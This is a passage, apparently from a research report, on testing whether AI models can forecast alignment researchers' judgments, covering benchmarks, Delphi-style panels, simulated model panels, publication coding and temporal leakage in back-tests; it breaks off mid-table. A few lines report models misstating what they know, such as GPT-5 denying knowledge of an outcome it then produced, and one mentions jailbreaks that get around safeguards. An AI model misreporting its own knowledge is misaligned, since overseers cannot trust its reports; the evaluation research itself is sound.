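By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other benchmarks. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent, and the last 20% from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Zero corresponds to random guessing. A model that gave the best possible LMCA ratings would still get only about 85 on that part, because human ratings are noisy, so the highest overall score a model can expect is:

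0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, with a 95% interval of about two points on either side. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues estimated loosely that LMCA would start to reach its limit about a year later.

To judge how well Opus 5 predicts experts' verdicts, a reader would need its LMCA score alone, because the total of 73.6 also includes two benchmarks that don't compare its answers with human ratings. Even with perfect scores on those two, Opus 5 would have needed (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA to reach that total, so its LMCA score was at least 56, against a ceiling of about 85.

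### Why the results differ

Opus 5 led the index in August and was at chance on TASTE in the same month, so the two projects must be measuring quite different things. The most obvious difference is what the raters had to judge. LMCA raters judged whether a critique refutes a text, which depends mostly on the text and the critique themselves, and they had a rubric that defines each score precisely. In TASTE, researchers judged whether a project is worth four months of someone's time, which depends on how the experiments would turn out, what others are working on and which risks matter most. The TASTE instructions describe the levels of the scale but leave each researcher to decide how to weigh these factors.

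Time spent rating can't explain much of the difference in agreement. LMCA raters took about 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique, much the same as raters took on a TASTE proposal, yet the LMCA raters agreed with each other far more.

Their agreement may come partly from having worked together. Emery Cooper supplied about two thirds of the ratings in both versions of the dataset, and the people who checked her work helped build the dataset and discussed disagreements with her along the way. One careful person using a fixed rubric gives consistent ratings, which are easier for a model to predict. But the result may reflect this group's idea of a good argument more than the field's. The TASTE researchers had not worked together on a shared standard in a comparable way.

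A fairly cheap experiment could separate the two explanations. Twenty alignment researchers from outside the project could rate a hundred LMCA critiques using the same rubric. If their errors against Emery Cooper's ratings were also around 0.15, the rubric would explain most of the high agreement among the original raters. If their errors were closer to GPT-5's 0.21, that agreement would mainly reflect who the original raters were, and GPT-5 would already agree with Cooper about as well as a typical outside expert does.

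The results so far support using a model to sort critiques of an argument by quality, particularly if a person reads the ones near the top. They don't support letting a model choose between research proposals for a researcher.

### Forecasts that neither project tested

Neither project includes a forecast like the one in the running example, which gives the percentage of a panel that will choose each point on the scale (5, 20, 15, 45 and 15%). TASTE treats one person's preference as the correct answer to each question. The models give probabilities, but Baig and colleagues turn them into choices before scoring, so good calibration doesn't improve a model's score. LMCA compares one set of ratings with another and deliberately avoids bottom-line questions, because its creators think people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions.

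A predictor that fails on TASTE could still predict a panel's average score well. If two researchers' scores correlate at only 0.09, nobody can accurately predict one researcher's score from the others' scores. But averaging many scores cancels out much of the individual noise. An average over sixty independent researchers would have a reliability of about 0.86, and a forecast could correlate with it at up to 0.93, though nobody has yet measured how close a model can get.

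The ratings behind TASTE could be used for a first test of whether a model can forecast the spread of researchers' judgments. They include 1,071 overall scores from before and after discussion, of which 14% are 1s, 35% are 2s, 37% are 3s, 12% are 4s and 2% are 5s. A model could forecast the spread of the four researchers' first scores for each of the 135 proposals, and a team could compare its ranked probability score with that of a baseline that always predicts the overall spread of first scores. Four scores provide little evidence about any single proposal, but the 135 proposals together could show whether the model forecasts better than the baseline. This would test only forecasts of how researchers judge proposals, so testing forecasts of what they think about passed honesty tests or AI systems that develop their own goals would require putting those questions to a panel.

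## Predicting where a panel ends up after discussion

The sixty researchers in the running example answered without discussing the questions first. Predicting what they would say after a day of debate requires predicting both their initial opinions and how discussion would change them. A team can test these two abilities separately if the panel answers both before and after the discussion.

### Delphi and IDEA

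The best-known procedure of this kind is the *Delphi process*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between rounds.

In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. The summary usually includes the median and the *interquartile range*, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts then answer again, and the cycle repeats. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites experts outside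 the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers. After the last round, the organiser reports a statistic, such as the median, and the experts don't have to agree on a joint statement.

In the original experiment, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody ever found out whether the right number was in the final range. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged markedly in most of RAND's experiments.

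Delphi panelists communicate only through the organiser, whereas the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to one another. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. Experts first clarify what the question means and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, so that they consider the extremes before settling on a number. They then see everyone's estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks questions such as what could make the true value unusually high. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

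Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and advise organisers to hold back background material until after the first round, because people tend to anchor on any number they see. They also stress that experts should use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, test each other's reasoning and share evidence, not to reach consensus.

### Better informed or just more alike

A verdict given after discussion can be a better target than one given before it, for the same reasons. In the running example, one panelist might take "goals of its own" to include any internal planning, and another might know of a relevant experiment that the rest have missed. A short conversation would fix both problems. Without it, the panel's answers would contain errors that no panelist would defend.

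But people also change their answers because they are tired, because a colleague sounds confident, or because compromising is polite. *Delphi Critique*, a methodological review of the Delphi process, argued that the process produces manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous name, but they can still defer to the median on the summary sheet. If only outliers have to justify their answers, they can most easily avoid the extra work by moving closer to the median.

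Agreement can also be a poor sign of accuracy. In Shao's study, 100 human groups discussed a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 24 groups reached full agreement, 11 on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. Shao could tell right from wrong agreement because the puzzle has a provable solution, but nobody could do so for a question about the goals of future AI systems.

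Researchers can look for conformity by having two panels discuss the same question separately. If discussion mainly corrects misreadings and spreads information, the panels should move closer together. If people mainly give in to whoever speaks first, each panel will agree internally, but the two may end up no closer to each other than before.

### Scoring the change

The predictor makes two forecasts of the panel's final answer. It makes the first from the question alone, and the team seals it before the first round. It makes the second after seeing the first-round answers, and the team seals it before discussion begins. The baseline forecast is the first-round median.

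The starfish example in Hemming and colleagues' guide shows why the first-round median is a good choice of forecast. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their average fell from 10.16 before discussion to 0.32 after it, and the true figure was 0.14. One expert's high estimate had inflated the first average. All the others had started at 0.50 or below, so the first-round median was no higher than 0.50, and a forecaster who repeated it would have been close to the panel's final average.

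Suppose twelve alignment researchers give probabilities for four statements, discuss them and answer again:

| Statement | First-round median | Final median | Forecast from the question alone | Forecast with first-round answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 65% | 52% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 45% | 33% |
| C | 75% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| D | 20% | 25% | 15% | 22% |

The squared errors, in points, are:

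No change: 15² + 0² + 5² + 5² = 275
Question alone: 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 825
With first-round answers: 7² + 3² + 2² + 3² = 71

The baseline's error is the change itself, so dividing by it gives a score for predicting the change:

With first-round answers: 1 − 71/275 = 0.74
Question alone: 1 − 825/275 = −2

A score of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it is no better than assuming that nobody moves, and a negative score means it is worse. The forecast's correlation with the final medians would be much less informative. Statements that start high usually end high, so a predictor that only copied the first-round medians would score 0.93.

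A team that wants to do without a panel needs a good enough forecast from the question alone. The −2 in this example means the team would have done better to collect only cold answers. If the forecast that also uses first-round answers is good, the team could send out a short survey and skip the meeting, which is the expensive part.

Four statements are far too few for a test. Statement A accounts for 225 of the 275 points, so a single lucky guess about it could decide the result. For answers on a five-point scale, the team can use the ranked probability score to compare the predicted and actual distributions of answers, with the first-round distribution as the baseline. This also tests how accurately the predictor forecasts the drop in disagreement.

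The specification sheet needs more entries for a test like this. If people leave after the first round, the team should recalculate the first-round median without them, or the change in the median will partly reflect who left. The team also has to decide how to count people who stay silent. About a fifth of the participants in Shao's human groups never posted a message, and the share of groups in full agreement ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao counted these silent participants. Some panelists should also answer twice without discussion, because people change their minds when they recheck their work, as Emery Cooper did with the critique ratings.

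### What discussion changed in TASTE and LMCA

TASTE included something close to the two-panel check, because the four researchers assigned to each question discussed the proposals in two separate pairs, a procedure that Baig and colleagues compare to IDEA. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair at the same stage, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

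| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall, the pairs' agreement fell by four points after discussion, which could easily be chance. It rose by nine points among strongly confident judgments, but the standard error of that difference is about eight points even if all the comparisons are independent. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Six of those fifteen points came from filtering alone, because strongly confident researchers already agreed 59% of the time before discussion.

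Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion did more than averaging would. They took the strongly confident judgments from before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. This gave 57% agreement with the other pair, on 44 comparisons, so averaging didn't explain the 68%. All seven researchers who gave strongly confident judgments after discussion agreed with outsiders more often on those than on their initial judgments overall. However, six of them supplied at most eight comparisons each, and the seventh, who supplied 30, improved only from 59% to 62%. Discussion may well help confident people, but TASTE is too small to show it.

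The effect might be small because so many disagreements were about expectations and priorities, which a short conversation rarely changes. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
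| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one dispute, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it seemed a sensible first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal, citing research on jailbroken models. They agreed to disagree, but she then gave both proposals a 3 while still nominally ranking her original choice first. She may have learned something from the research or simply been polite, and her scores would be the same either way. A predictor of final answers therefore has to model politeness as well as arguments.

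LMCA's raters moved much closer together during their seven to eight hours of discussion. Four people had rated all 52 critiques and two others had rated some of them. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average:

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' initial ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
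| GPT-5's ratings | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Disagreements about how much of a critique was correct often came from careless estimates, and raters settled them easily. In one case, raters who held opposite views on a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Only three large disagreements remained: one about interpretation, one about whether a thought experiment was intuitively compelling, and one about whether the original text had already taken the objection into account.

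Part of the contrast with TASTE comes from whom the raters were compared with. Cooper and colleagues compared raters with their own group's average, so conformity would have counted as success, unlike in Baig and colleagues' comparison with people outside the conversation. The rule against changing a score just because others disagreed should have limited conformity, but measuring how much of the convergence would carry over to other experts would require a second group to discuss the same critiques.

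GPT-5 was further from the final average than any rater had been before discussion. The raters had a slight advantage because their own final scores are part of that average. GPT-5 was also giving its own opinion, without having seen anyone's first ratings. Cooper and colleagues keep the first ratings alongside the revised ones, so a team could give a model the first ratings and ask it to forecast the final average. To be useful, the model would have to beat the average of the first ratings, which is probably much closer to the final average than GPT-5 was.

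### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts can also argue for months and hardly change their views. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. They worked through four stages, alone and in groups, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The resulting report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), found large disagreements, widest on AI, and minimal convergence.

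The commentary *The Extinction Tournament* compares the results with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16% chance of extinction by 2100. His estimate is 16 times the superforecasters' figure for all causes together (1%) and 2.5 times the experts' (about 6%). For extinction caused by AI, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people who were concerned. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here included outcomes short of extinction, such as very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to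 20%.

The "no change" baseline would have been very hard to beat here. A forecast based on the finding from Delphi studies that discussion brings people together might have been near the halfway point, about 12%, which neither group came close to accepting. A median for all 22 people would have been almost as misleading, because it would fall in the gap between the two groups. For questions like this, the forecast should give a separate starting point and expected change for each school of thought.

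Later evidence gave the superforecasters some reason to reconsider. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both had underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, the superforecasters more so. Benchmark results don't settle how likely extinction is, but they show that holding firm through months of argument doesn't prove a group is right.

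### Panels made of language models

A predictor can forecast the result of a discussion directly, or a team can have language models simulate the discussion. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a model plays a panel of experts with different backgrounds who estimate quantities for risk assessments. After each round, another instance acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without naming the experts, and the panel answers again. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026) describes a similar system, DeLLMphi, which gives each simulated expert examples from a different superforecaster.

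*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a Delphi panel of virtual experts to help judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. GPT-4o-mini played all 50 experts, in 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. Because one model played every role, the experts shared the same gaps in knowledge and lacked the varied training and experience that 50 human experts would bring.

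In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Google's Gemini answered a questionnaire about insomnia, and on 95% of items it matched the direction of the ratings given by a new panel of senior sleep experts. But if the experts endorsed most of the statements, a model that always agreed would also score well. The questionnaire also came from an earlier Delphi study, so Gemini may have been trained on the original panel's conclusions. A fair test would report how often the experts endorsed a statement and how well Gemini matched them on the items they didn't endorse.

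*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study using language models. In the original study, 24 experts answered 180 questions about AI in pathology and reached consensus on 141 of them (78.3%). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each answered every question five times at each of three levels of randomness, and every combination of model and randomness level reached consensus more often than the experts. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, but as a forecast of the human panel it is wrong, because the models reached consensus on some questions where the experts did not.

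The models' consensus was also close to inevitable, because five answers from one model at the lowest randomness setting are nearly identical. The models matched the human experts more often when the randomness was higher. They also received no feedback between rounds, so the study tested answers given without feedback, not the Delphi process. The models were old even when the paper came out, but a newer model would have the same problem if a team treated its repeated answers as a panel.

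Shao's experiment more closely matches the test with first-round answers. Its AI groups started from real participants' answers and agreed far more often than the human groups. The agents kept the answers they were supposed to represent in only 35% of cases when the model answered directly and 17% when it reasoned first.

Shao also ran the agents without letting them see one another's messages. Agreement among the directly answering agents fell from 87% to 31%, so most of their agreement came from the conversation. Among the reasoning agents, it fell only from 100% to 91%. They had agreed mainly because copies of the same model reach the same answer by reasoning, whatever opinion they start from. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of the reasoning groups unanimously chose a wrong answer.

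These results come from a logic puzzle, and the bias may be different on questions of opinion. Shao mentions a subjective task on which the agents converged too little. A team using a simulated panel for alignment questions should therefore measure the bias on its own questions. It can give the agents a real panel's first-round answers and run them with and without access to one another's messages. If the agents move to the same answer in both cases, that answer reflects the model's own opinion, and simulating the discussion adds nothing to the forecast.

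## Using later publications as a delayed check

Researchers also give their opinions without being asked, in papers, essays and forum posts. A team can forecast what a named researcher or group will argue in print by a set date, then have people who haven't seen the forecast identify the position taken in whatever was published. In the running example, the predictor could forecast what each of a hundred alignment researchers will have published by the end of 2027 on whether a question-answering AI would develop goals of its own.

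### Reading a verdict from a text

In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers by their position on whether humans are causing global warming. This is a large-scale example of reading verdicts from texts, though the study had no forecast to check. Two raters labelled each abstract independently, seeing only the title and the abstract. The raters disagreed on 33% of labels at first and on 16% after comparing their reasons anonymously. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

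An alignment team could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Before the forecast, list the researchers, the question, the kinds of text that count and the closing date. Write a codebook that defines the labels "agrees", "disagrees", "undecided" and "no position", with examples of each.
2. After the closing date, have someone who will not label anything collect the researchers' texts on the subject and remove names, employers, acknowledgements and phrases like "as I argued last year".
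3. Have two coders label every text independently, without knowing the forecast. For each label, they copy out the sentence that supports it.
4. Calculate the coders' agreement from these first labels.
5. Let the coders compare reasons and revise. A third coder settles the remaining disagreements.
6. If someone has published several texts, use the latest one that takes a position.
7. Open the sealed forecast and score it.

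Alignment is a small field, so coders will sometimes recognise an author from the argument alone. They also have their own opinions. Cook and colleagues' raters accepted the climate consensus, and *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticised the study for not testing for systematic differences between raters. An alignment team could choose two coders with opposite views and check whether each tends to find their own view in ambiguous texts.

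For step 4, the team can use Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* points out that alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. Suppose two coders label 40 texts and disagree on 8. Their 80 labels consist of 24 "agrees", 12 "disagrees" and 44 "no position".

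Observed disagreement: 8/40 = 0.20
Expected disagreement: 1 − (24 × 23 + 12 × 11 + 44 × 43)/(80 × 79) ≈ 0.59
Alpha: 1 − 0.20/0.59 ≈ 0.66

Content analysts commonly want an alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of at least 0.80, and about 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Raw agreement on 80% of texts can fall short of both. The correction matters most when one label dominates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had two AI models judge whether later papers matched forecasts of research ideas. In one set of forecasts, the two judges agreed on 95% of pairs, but most pairs were non-matches, and a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.54. Human annotators working on an earlier version of the test reached just 0.135.

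### Papers that take no position

Of the climate abstracts, 66.4% took no position on the cause of warming, and 97.1% of the rest accepted the consensus. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own full papers, the authors rated 53.8% of those with no position in the abstract as endorsing the consensus. Coders should therefore read the whole text. Even then, silence is hard to interpret, because researchers seldom restate what everyone around them accepts. It can mean agreement, indecision or lack of interest, and counting it as any one of these would be a guess.

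A better rule is to ask for two forecasts per researcher: the probability that they will publish a position by the closing date, and the probability that the position will be "agrees" if they do. Researchers who publish no position count only towards the first score. Researchers who call the evidence inconclusive have taken a position, so they count towards both.

Suppose the predictor gives a 0.3 probability that a researcher will publish on a question and a 0.6 probability that the researcher will agree if they do publish. If the researcher then publishes an essay that agrees, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.16. If the researcher publishes nothing, the first error is 0.09 and the second forecast isn't scored. A single combined score would be misleading, because most researchers will publish nothing on most questions, and a predictor could do well by forecasting that for everyone.

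### Who publishes, and what

Even perfect coding can give a false picture of the field. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on the running example, and half of those who agree publish their view but only a fifth of those who disagree do:

Agree: 50 × 0.5 = 25 texts
Disagree: 50 × 0.2 = 10 texts
Share agreeing in print: 25/35 ≈ 71%

This could easily happen, because someone who expects AI systems to develop goals has a warning to give, while someone who doesn't may see nothing to write about.

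In general, selection multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two publication rates, here 2.5. If the team knows only that this ratio is between 0.4 and 2.5, then 71% agreement in print could correspond to anywhere from 50% to 86% agreement in the field. Collecting more papers doesn't narrow that range. Asking a random sample of researchers both what they think and whether they have published it would help, and it takes only one extra survey question.

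Selection also penalises a predictor that is accurate about the field. If it gave 0.5 to "agrees" for each of the 35 texts, its Brier score would be 0.25. A predictor that reflected only what the literature tends to say, and gave 0.71 each time, would score a better 0.20. A good score on publications is therefore evidence of skill at forecasting publications, and the team needs the publication rates before it can draw any conclusions about the field.

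Changes of mind are probably overrepresented in publications too. Suppose 10 of 200 researchers change their minds in a year and 6 of them write about it, while 19 of the 190 with steady views restate them. Reversals would then make up 24% of the texts, although only 5% of the researchers changed their minds. A forecast of "no change" would seem much less accurate when checked against these texts than against a repeated survey.

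Co-authorship makes it harder to attribute a verdict to one person. The AI papers collected for *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) have about five authors on average, and a conclusion that five people will sign may not be exactly what any of them thinks. The team can check forecasts about individuals against single-author texts only. It can still use a paper by a named group if it forecasts the group's published position rather than the members' private views.

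Employers and funders can also influence what researchers publish. A company may discourage staff from writing that its own safety approach is failing, and a group with funding to study a risk has a reason to emphasise it. Reviewers may ask researchers to tone down a bold claim. Company researchers who rarely publish will be under-represented, as they are in surveys that recruit from conference papers.

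### Back-testing with a cut-off date

Waiting until the end of 2027 is slow, so a team may prefer to run the test on a past period. The team gives the predictor only text from before a cut-off date, say 1 January 2025, and asks it to forecast what researchers argued during 2025. The answers already exist, so the team can score the forecasts the same day. But the test is invalid if later text reaches the predictor, and the dates attached to text are unreliable.

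A 2025 book chapter may reprint an argument that its author first posted in 2022, and a coder who uses the later date will count an old opinion as new. Li and colleagues prevent this by dating each paper by its first submission. The team could still mistake new text for old. A paper first posted in June may have gained a reply to its critics in December, and if the team downloads the current version and treats it as evidence from June, the predictor's input will include that reply. Even historical archives can contain newer text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the words "Digitized by Google".

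Leakage is worse with web pages, which can change after they are first published. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and used Google's date filter to find pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page was a missile database first published in 2017 that had entries up to 2023. Another was an old article with later information in the list of related stories beside it. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model got a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the strongly leaking pages, compared with 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks. An alignment essay would leak in the same way if its author had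 later added "I no longer believe this" at the top.

The best protection against leaks of later information is a copy of the documents saved at the time. The search method also matters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology was prominent in the results, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected the institute's later importance. A simple word-matching search over saved documents avoids this problem.

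Limiting what the model itself knows is harder. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers state a training cut-off to help users, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cut-off varies by source and topic, so a model's knowledge of alignment posts might be more recent than its knowledge of other subjects. Models can also misreport what they know. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome and then produced the correct value. Telling a model to ignore later events also fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. That paper instead checks the date of each claim in the model's written reasoning, though a forecast could still depend on something the model never wrote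 down.

Even a faint memory of the later publication is enough to distort the result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome. Suppose a predictor's honest forecast is a 0.4 probability that a researcher will publish "agrees", and the researcher does. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory of the researcher's essay moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

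Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. This check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off, but scores decline with time even without leakage, because models legitimately know more about the period near the cut-off. Four of five leading models did significantly better on older questions than on newer ones, the pattern that auditors read as leakage, although every question had resolved after their training data ended. A team needs some reference to separate leakage from this ordinary decline. It could look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. It could also run a second model with an earlier cut-off on the same questions and subtract that model's decline, provided its legitimate knowledge fades in a similar way.

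Training a model only on old text avoids the problem. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. For alignment arguments, that bound may be very low, because the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters each. It is safest to test a current model only on texts that first appeared after its release, which leaves nine months of publications for a model that came out nine months ago.

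Hindsight can also affect which questions the team chooses. Someone designing a test in 2026 may remember that a certain researcher reversed their position in 2025 and include a question about it for that reason. The team can avoid this by asking the same questions about everyone on a list that existed before the cut-off, such as the speakers at a 2024 workshop.

### What existing tests measure

Several projects already compare forecasts with later publications, but most forecast what researchers will work on rather than their opinions. Li and colleagues gave models the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a certain month and asked for five research ideas, then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched any of them. With the best way of summarising the earlier papers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1.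 But Qwen's ideas were vaguer, and the match rate rose from 21% for the most specific forecasts to 41% for the most general. Forecasts of opinions have the same weakness, since "will express concern about AI goals" fits almost any alignment paper. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that scoring proposals by their similarity to later papers also rewards mainstream ideas.

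*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting a named researcher. In one task, a model sees a professor's papers from 2021 to 2024 and must identify which of several anonymous 2025 papers the professor wrote. A model could succeed by knowing the professor's topics, without knowing what the professor concluded. Ajith and colleagues gave models the earlier work that a real future paper built on and had them write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5's attempts averaged 5.64 on a ten-point scale of similarity to the real paper, and 5.72 when it could also see the authors' previous papers. The added information barely helped, though it might help more with predicting a researcher's position.

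TastyBench measures how much attention papers receive. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. Models read summaries of two papers' core ideas at a time and predicted which would rank higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective with every prompt. With only 38 papers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so the test could easily miss a modest ability to predict the ranking. All the papers also had at least 20 citations, which excluded the clearest failures. Citations also don't show whether later researchers agreed with a paper, because it gains one whether the citing author praises or attacks it.

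In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with expert opinion. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 on which reviewers largely agreed about whether the methods were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results, and twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the plan was sound. On average, they approved 74.0% of the plans that reviewers had rated low. A stricter prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the sound plans. The result doesn't seem to depend on models remembering the papers, because the false approval rate was still 77.5% when models whose training data probably ended before 2026 judged submissions from that year.

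The reviewers had seen full papers with results, so Ho and colleagues also had twelve researchers judge 327 of the plans without the papers, one researcher per plan. Based on the published percentages, these judgments matched the reviewers' on about 260 plans, or 80%. GPT-5.4, the most balanced model with the standard prompt, matched the researchers on about 72%. Calling every plan unsound would have matched the researchers on 74% but missed all the sound plans. SoundnessBench therefore tests forecasts of real expert verdicts, but those verdicts concern the quality of a method and come from people who had been asked for a score.

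An "autocomplete" experiment from July 2026 used four alignment papers published that year. It gave seven models each paper's main finding, withheld the papers' 36 follow-up findings, and allowed the models up to 64 attempts per paper to propose the missing experiments. GPT-5.5 did best, recovering about 21 of the 36 on average, compared with 16 for Claude Fable 5. Recovery varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The other five concerned a training technique that none of the models connected with the main finding.

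Here, models had to predict what a research team chose to do. A proposal counted as correct if it described the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result, so a model could get a perfect score while being wrong about everything the team concluded. The experiment also illustrates how unreliable a model's account of its own memory is. Two smaller models said they recognised one of the papers, but neither could name any of its six authors.

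### What publications add to a survey

None of these tests involves forecasting the position a researcher will take unprompted on an open question, but a team could add such forecasts to its survey with little extra work. In the running example, the sealed file could include forecasts of each panelist's survey answer and of what they will publish by the end of 2027, provided the panelists consent. The survey answer takes two minutes, while a published argument may follow months of work and criticism from colleagues. Panelists also choose the question and wording when they publish, so the survey form can't have shaped the verdict.

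Comparing the two forecasts for panelists who both answer the survey and publish would show whether the predictor predicts considered opinions as well as quick ones. If it predicts the survey well but the publications badly, the team should hesitate to use it for decisions that depend on careful judgment. The comparison covers only panelists who publish, who may be few. With 35 texts, the share that agrees has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, before accounting for selection. The developers will probably have replaced the predictor by the time the texts are available, so the result will be better evidence about the forecasting method than about the model then in use.

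## Calibration on settled questions and consistency on the rest

After a few surveys, a team will have enough forecasts with known outcomes to check whether statements its predictor gives a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time. For the few questions that have since been answered, it can also check whether the experts were right. Most conceptual questions are never settled, and for those the team can only check whether the predictor's answers are consistent with one another.

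### Reading a reliability diagram

Suppose the predictor gave a probability for each of 100 statements, one per survey question, of the form "at least half of the panel will agree with this claim". To draw a *reliability diagram*, the team groups the forecasts by probability and plots one point per group. The point's horizontal position is the group's forecast probability, and its vertical position is the share of the group's statements that came true.

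| Forecast | Number of statements | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
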